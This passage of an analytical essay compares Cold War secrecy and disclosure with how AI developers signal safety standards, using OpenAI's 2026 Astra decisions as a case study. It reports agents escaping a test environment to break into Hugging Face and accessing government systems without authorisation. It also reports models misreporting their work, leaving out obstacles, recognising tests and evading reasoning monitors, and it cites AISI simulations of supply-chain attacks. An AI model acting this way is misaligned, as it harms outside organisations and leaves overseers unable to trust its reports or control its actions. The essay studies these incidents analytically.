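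Announcing Perimeter might not have convinced the Americans either. In Kubrick's film, an American general calls the machine a trick when the Soviet ambassador reveals it. The Soviet Union might have had to demonstrate the system to be believed, which would have helped the Americans look for ways to disable it. Fear of such countermeasures is one possible reason for the secrecy, though habit could also explain it.

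Perimeter automated part of the Soviet Union's nuclear retaliation, which the Americans might have considered reckless if they had known about it. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths did not have to fire at the first uncertain warning of an attack. The system could therefore have been both a threat and a safety measure, but Soviet secrecy kept the United States from considering either possibility.

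### What is worth showing

The American government faced a similar choice with its own secret capabilities, and sometimes chose to reveal them. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it has, or could develop, another way to do the same job and when the rival would struggle to respond. Long explained on an International Security podcast, *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), that some capabilities depend on a weakness the enemy can repair once it knows about it, like a flaw in software, so revealing them may make them useless. The table combines the two conditions.

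| | Rival would respond slowly | Rival could respond quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has other ways to do the job | Safest to reveal | Depends on the case |
| Owner has no other way | Depends on the case | Conceal |

Their main example is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s this gave the United States a rare source of warning of a major war. It kept the ability secret because it expected that the Soviet navy could easily counter it once they knew. A spy ring led by John Walker revealed it to Moscow, though not to the public. According to Long, the Soviets then built missiles with much longer range and kept their submarines closer to home. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, puts more weight on a longstanding Soviet preference for defence, which longer-range missiles allowed the Soviets to act on.

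By the 1980s the Americans had regained much of the ability and believed the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quieter submarines. American admirals then discussed this openly, including before Congress, to convince Moscow that it could not keep up. Long thinks such disclosures work best in peacetime, because a rival that backs down in a crisis can fix its weaknesses and return two years later unless the first side has secured a lasting political gain. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* is more positive about disclosure in crises, suggesting that revealing a secret capability may substitute for military action or make brinkmanship less risky.

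Holmes recommends that governments show what a weapon can do and hide how it does it. Green and Long give the example of stealth aircraft, which American officials let the Soviet Union know about while apparently feeding it false technical details. The Soviet Union could have done the same with Perimeter by demonstrating that firing orders would get through while hiding the rockets that would send them. Publicising the locks was easier, because knowing that a bomb has a lock doesn't help a rival open it.

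The renunciation of biological weapons fits this scheme less well. The United States was trying to prove that it lacked a capability, so it had nothing to demonstrate. Showing Soviet visitors empty buildings could not rule out a programme in a building they had not seen. Deception also does more harm here. Lying about how stealth works can protect a real advantage, but the false reports about biological weapons undermined a true statement that the United States wanted Moscow to believe.

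### How far AI companies resemble Cold War governments

AI research has the same dual-use problem as biology. The tools that Soviet scientists wanted for weapons could also produce medicines, and the Soviet Union hid much of its programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A developer that says it has stopped working on a dangerous AI agent may use the same staff and chips to improve its coding tools. A rival that sees only the cancelled product faces the same difficulty as the Soviet visitors of 1972, particularly if the developer still uses the agent internally.

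Rival companies may also have people like Smirnov. A research director who wants more chips has a reason to tell the board that a competitor's pause is fake, and a safety team that wants more time has a reason to call it sincere. The board's belief then depends on both what the competitor did and which of them the board listens to. An executive could guard against this by having people with no stake in the answer assess the competitor.

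Green and Long's questions suggest that some safety measures should be easy for companies to share. A company gives away little by showing that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. Details of how it monitors agents are more sensitive, because an attacker or a misbehaving agent could use them to avoid detection, so the company might show them only to a neutral auditor. But as with the nuclear locks, a measure that every company can easily copy will make them all safer without showing which of them is strict.

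The comparison is weaker because AI companies sell products. The Soviet Union never had to sell its biological weapons, so it could hide them for as long as its staff kept quiet. It had been a treaty member for fourteen years before a defector exposed the program. An AI company needs revenue, so it will probably release a withheld model, or products built on it, which rivals can then test. It also has far more observers than a Soviet laboratory did, including former employees, journalists, cloud providers and investors.

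But AI also changes much faster. A biological weapons laboratory that closed in 1970 would have taken years to rebuild, which gave the other side time to look for a new one. An AI company that has kept the weights can resume a cancelled project in a day. Its competitors may have to decide whether to believe the cancellation before their own next release, months later, so they can't wait twenty years to see whether anyone finds a hidden programme.

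## OpenAI's Astra decisions of 2026 as a test case

In little more than three months between August and November 2026, OpenAI delayed a powerful model, released it, cancelled its successor and then released another. This gave its rivals four related decisions to interpret, and OpenAI explained them more fully in public than AI companies usually do.

### From the Hugging Face incident to GPT-6.2 Astra

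In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

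On 14 August, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider pause on some of its model work. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it had stopped certain training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It had held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. A spokesperson made a broader claim to Forlini, that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Rivals could not see which runs had stopped, so they could not tell how much research OpenAI had given up.

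Also on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. Only a small group of testers, including the US government, got its most advanced hacking functions.

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It again paused training of its most advanced models, according to Beaumont. On 28 September, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

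OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published its safety account, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at the "High" level for helping AI to improve itself. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

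### How much of the August delay was a choice

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. She argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, whether they choose to or have to. To infer OpenAI's safety standards from the pause, a rival needs to know whether OpenAI paused by choice or because it had to.

Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so OpenAI had to secure its test environments regardless of how much risk it normally accepted. Forlini reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. This was also a cancellation, but almost any developer would have done the same.

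OpenAI's framework also required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, so the company delayed partly to comply with a written rule. But several companies had recently weakened their rules on pausing, so OpenAI deserves some credit for following its own. It also slowed down when it only suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, whereas a lax developer could have carried on until it had proof.

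The spokesperson said Astra was late because of the pause after Hugging Face and because OpenAI then "took extra time" to make the launch safe. The extra time is better evidence of a strict standard than the pause is, but the spokesperson put the whole delay at "a certain number of weeks" and didn't say how much of it was extra time.

The restrictions on the released model may be more informative than the delay. According to Forlini, OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI therefore accepted the risk of giving a few vetted testers the full hacking functions, but not the risk of giving them to all its customers, even though wider access would probably have brought in more money.

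### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more inclined to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Observers could read the cancellation as evidence that OpenAI was strict or that the model was unusually bad. They could also suspect that OpenAI wanted publicity before selling shares, or that it feared regulators and further resignations.

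Both faults would make an agent a worse product and more dangerous, so even a lax developer might have dropped a model that had them badly enough. How much rivals can infer about OpenAI's safety standard from the cancellation therefore depends on how severe the faults were.

Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to make its unreleased work sound nearly good enough. OpenAI's plans are better evidence. It had intended to launch the model within days or weeks, so it presumably hadn't found disastrous faults earlier in testing. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which suggests it thought further training could correct the faults. But Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out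 that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. Outsiders therefore could not judge how serious the failures were.

OpenAI gave up something customers would have valued, because GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. According to Beaumont, the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A developer that cared only about sales might have released the model with a warning.

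OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Jackson expected some people to claim that OpenAI had cancelled the launch to excite investors. OpenAI did tell investors in the announcement that it had a more capable model and expected to build better ones. But a company that sells agents does not obviously benefit from admitting that its newest agent deceives users.

The market reaction also counts slightly against this explanation. Jackson saw signs that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems, and linked to a report of falling Asian chip shares. He thought OpenAI must have noticed before it made the announcement. Chip shares are only an indirect measure of what investors thought of OpenAI, because investors might expect the company to buy fewer chips and still think better of it. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares that could have measured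 this more directly.

A coming share sale could have influenced the decision in a less cynical way, by making a scandal more expensive. Suppose a launch would bring in 3 units of profit and carry a 10 per cent chance of a scandal. If a scandal before the sale would cost the company 40, the expected loss is 4, which is more than the profit, so even a lax developer waits. If a scandal after the sale would cost only 10, the expected loss falls to 1 and the same developer launches. A rival could test this explanation by watching whether OpenAI becomes less careful after it sells its shares.

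OpenAI's advertising may have given it another reason to wait. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called that model the world's most intelligent and aligned. Releasing a less honest successor a month or two later would have undermined that claim, whatever OpenAI's safety standard was.

OpenAI probably lost less than it seems by cancelling the release on the eve of its developer conference. It had planned an October debut, so it may never have intended to launch the model at the event on 29 September. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) said it was unclear whether a new version of Astra would be among the announcements. OpenAI also had "dots" to show, which are always-on agents that run on the model it had already released. It added an appendix about them to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the conference.

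OpenAI may not have fully controlled the timing either. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. But Jain had given the Journal an interview, so OpenAI was at least willing to have the story told.

Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson. Those promises weren't binding, and the users could still use GPT-6 Astra, so many may have stayed. But OpenAI could have foreseen losing some customers, which makes it less likely that it cancelled the model purely for publicity.

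OpenAI also lost less than the word "cancelled" suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 50 days later, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have been released. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a sceptical review on the forum LessWrong, claimed in September that OpenAI could largely train GPT-6.1 within a week. If so, OpenAI had not invested much in the version it dropped. It would have lost even less if its own staff kept using the model.

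Fear of regulators is harder to rule out. In August, the administration had briefed companies on a framework for reviewing new models but left important terms undefined, so companies had reason to look responsible while officials worked out the details. OpenAI also had a White House meeting the next day and a damaged reputation with governments to repair. Jackson notes that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data and that the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. A lax developer under the same pressures might also have cancelled the model.

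OpenAI's employees could also have influenced the decision, since its researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during testing. By mid-August, the company had lost its previous head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two others who had led safety work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom thought the August pause was a genuine effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more researchers would have left without it.

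If executives cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to keep their researchers, the decision is still useful evidence of how much risk OpenAI will accept while those researchers work there and can threaten to leave. A rival should rely on the decision less if the researchers do leave.

The two faults are probably the main reason OpenAI cancelled this model, since they explain why it treated the model differently from GPT-6 Astra, a similar one it had released 25 days earlier. OpenAI already faced the coming share sale and the threat of resignations when it released GPT-6 Astra, but these may still have made it less willing to overlook the faults. The White House meeting may have added to the pressure.

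### One model released, the next withheld

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and cancelled its successor, so its standard should be at least as high as its estimate of the first model's risk and below its estimate of the second's. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra adds a third decision. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about how the later models differed from GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Decision | Behaviour | Abilities |
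|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled 28 September | More deceptive and more likely to act without permission | Better at writing and at completing hard tasks alone |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released 17 November | Similar on most tests, but more likely to leave out obstacles | Better at cybersecurity |

Suppose OpenAI had scored the risk of GPT-6 Astra at 5, GPT-6.2 Astra at 6 and GPT-6.1 Astra at 7. A rival that knew these scores could place OpenAI's standard between 6 and 7.

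OpenAI published no such scores for each model's overall risk. Jain's comparison puts GPT-6.1 Astra above its predecessor on two kinds of misbehaviour, but a standard applies to the total risk that remains after safeguards. If GPT-6.2 Astra's stronger safeguards made it safer overall than GPT-6 Astra, its release did not narrow the bracket.

OpenAI's standard may also have changed between these decisions. It could have become stricter between 3 and 28 September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites. If so, OpenAI might not have released GPT-6 Astra at the end of the month either.

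OpenAI's standard could have loosened by November. Leaving known obstacles out of reports is similar to the dishonesty that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. This fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have become more tolerant after seven weeks in which competitors could catch up. A rival cannot tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests.

Mowshowitz doubts that similar alignment scores mean similar behaviour. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at recognising when it was being tested. If Astra behaves worse in ordinary use than in tests, OpenAI released a riskier model than it thought, and OpenAI's standard is stricter than the model's behaviour suggests.

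OpenAI had withdrawn one model but carried on with the rest of the 6.1 series. On 26 October, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A rival could also wrongly infer from the cancelled model's name that OpenAI had stopped the whole series.

### What the UK test added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results on 28 September, the day of the cancellation. In simulations that put no real systems at risk, AISI gave the model cybersecurity exercises and measured how often the model attacked software projects outside them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such actions to see what the model would attempt without them.

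Constantin reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra carried out complete attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI then repeated the ten scenarios most likely to provoke attacks and made it clearer that anything not listed was off limits. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

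OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models the other way round. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

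Both sets of results could be right, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI's Hugging Face test checked whether a model given a very hard task would attack the security systems around it, while AISI's checked whether it would attack outsiders. AISI's headline figure also counts complete attacks, so a skilled model could score worse than a less skilled one that tried just as often.

Recognising the simulation may also have changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. A model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better if it thinks somebody is watching. According to Jackson, AISI's Robert Kirk still found the results concerning, because the model was unsure whether it was in a simulation and attacked even targets it had described as real.

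OpenAI's figures are not always comparable even with each other. In what seems to be the same test or a similar one, the company reported GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misbehaviour as 56 per cent on 1 September and 48 per cent on the launch page two days later. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it changes its policies, data and graders. On 9 September, it added that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable.

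A rival therefore could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra was riskier by comparing AISI's 29.2 per cent for the first with an OpenAI score for the second. It would need to see both models in the same test, with the same instructions and safeguards, and it could not buy access to a cancelled model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) later compared GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on one simulated company network. That test can rank the models by hacking ability, but not by how often they misbehave unprompted or how dangerous they are with their safeguards on.

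AISI's test gave rivals information that OpenAI's tests had not. Its results suggest that OpenAI was relying partly on filters, monitoring and clear instructions to contain a model that sometimes went beyond what it was told to do. A competitor that read only OpenAI's account might have thought the released model almost never did this.

OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale after the results, and a day after AISI published them, it documented always-on agents that run on the model. Its standard evidently allows it to release a model with this tendency if it trusts the surrounding safeguards. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse.

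Another outside test led OpenAI to change a model before release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with its external filters off rarely refused the dangerous requests in one test, while versions with full safeguards refused them from the start. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later, including one that refused every request in the test. The correction was good, but it was quick and did not visibly delay the launch, so a lax developer would probably have made it too.

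### Why Anthropic did not pause

Anthropic's statement of 14 August could mean that the company had better safeguards than OpenAI or that it accepted more risk. Rivals would see the same decision either way.

Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Its record supports this only in part. Axios reported that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, though they had not escaped from a test environment as OpenAI's had. Someone had accidentally given them internet access. This suggests that Anthropic's models were less persistent than OpenAI's, but the accident was also a failure of safeguards.

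The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident in one of its own evaluations. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its filters. It published a further investigation of Mythos 5 in October.

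These numbers make it harder to believe that Anthropic could continue because its models did not have OpenAI's problem. They do not show that Anthropic's models misbehave more often in general. A fair comparison would account for how many runs each model had, and for the fact that one persistent agent can take many actions in a single run. AISI was also operating the model itself, so Anthropic's internal monitoring, which is part of the protection it relies on, may not have applied.

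Anthropic also had commercial reasons to sound confident. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors who disliked talk of safety problems would have been glad to hear that its work could continue. METR later found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, which is another reason to check the company's account of its own risks before accepting it.

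Anthropic may have been unwilling to stop alone. In June, it had called for a global pause in AI development, but since February its policy had ruled out committing unilaterally to what it recommended for the whole industry. A company can consistently want everybody to stop and refuse to go first. Its decision to continue would then be evidence of how little it trusted its competitors, and weaker evidence of the risk it would accept if they all slowed down. Anthropic's statement was not a response to OpenAI's wider pause, which OpenAI announced four days later, although OpenAI had already slowed Astra when Anthropic made the statement.

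A rival should therefore lower its opinion of Anthropic's standard only slightly. Suppose a lax developer had a 90 per cent chance of continuing in August, and a strict one still had a 70 per cent chance because strict developers tend to have good safeguards. A rival that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic was strict would lower that to 44 per cent after seeing it continue. Rivals could learn more if outside testers ran both companies' models on the same tasks with each company's own safeguards on.

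### What competitors did next

Jackson worried that competitors would exploit the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. He thought Anthropic might want to take advantage of any delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were further behind, had huge incentives to release their latest models despite safety concerns.

Their visible conduct was mixed. By mid-August, the leading companies had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, but it did not commit any of them to stop. In the week that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Companies usually prepare such launches long in advance, so the updates do not show that the three were racing to exploit OpenAI's delay. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next major model until January,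 the opposite of what Jackson had feared.

Public records do not establish what any of these companies believed about OpenAI's standard. Anthropic might have postponed its training because it had concluded that OpenAI was becoming stricter, so Anthropic could safely slow down too. It might equally have thought that OpenAI was struggling with badly behaved models and would not catch up before January. Anthropic's chief executive said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, which does not depend on any belief about OpenAI.
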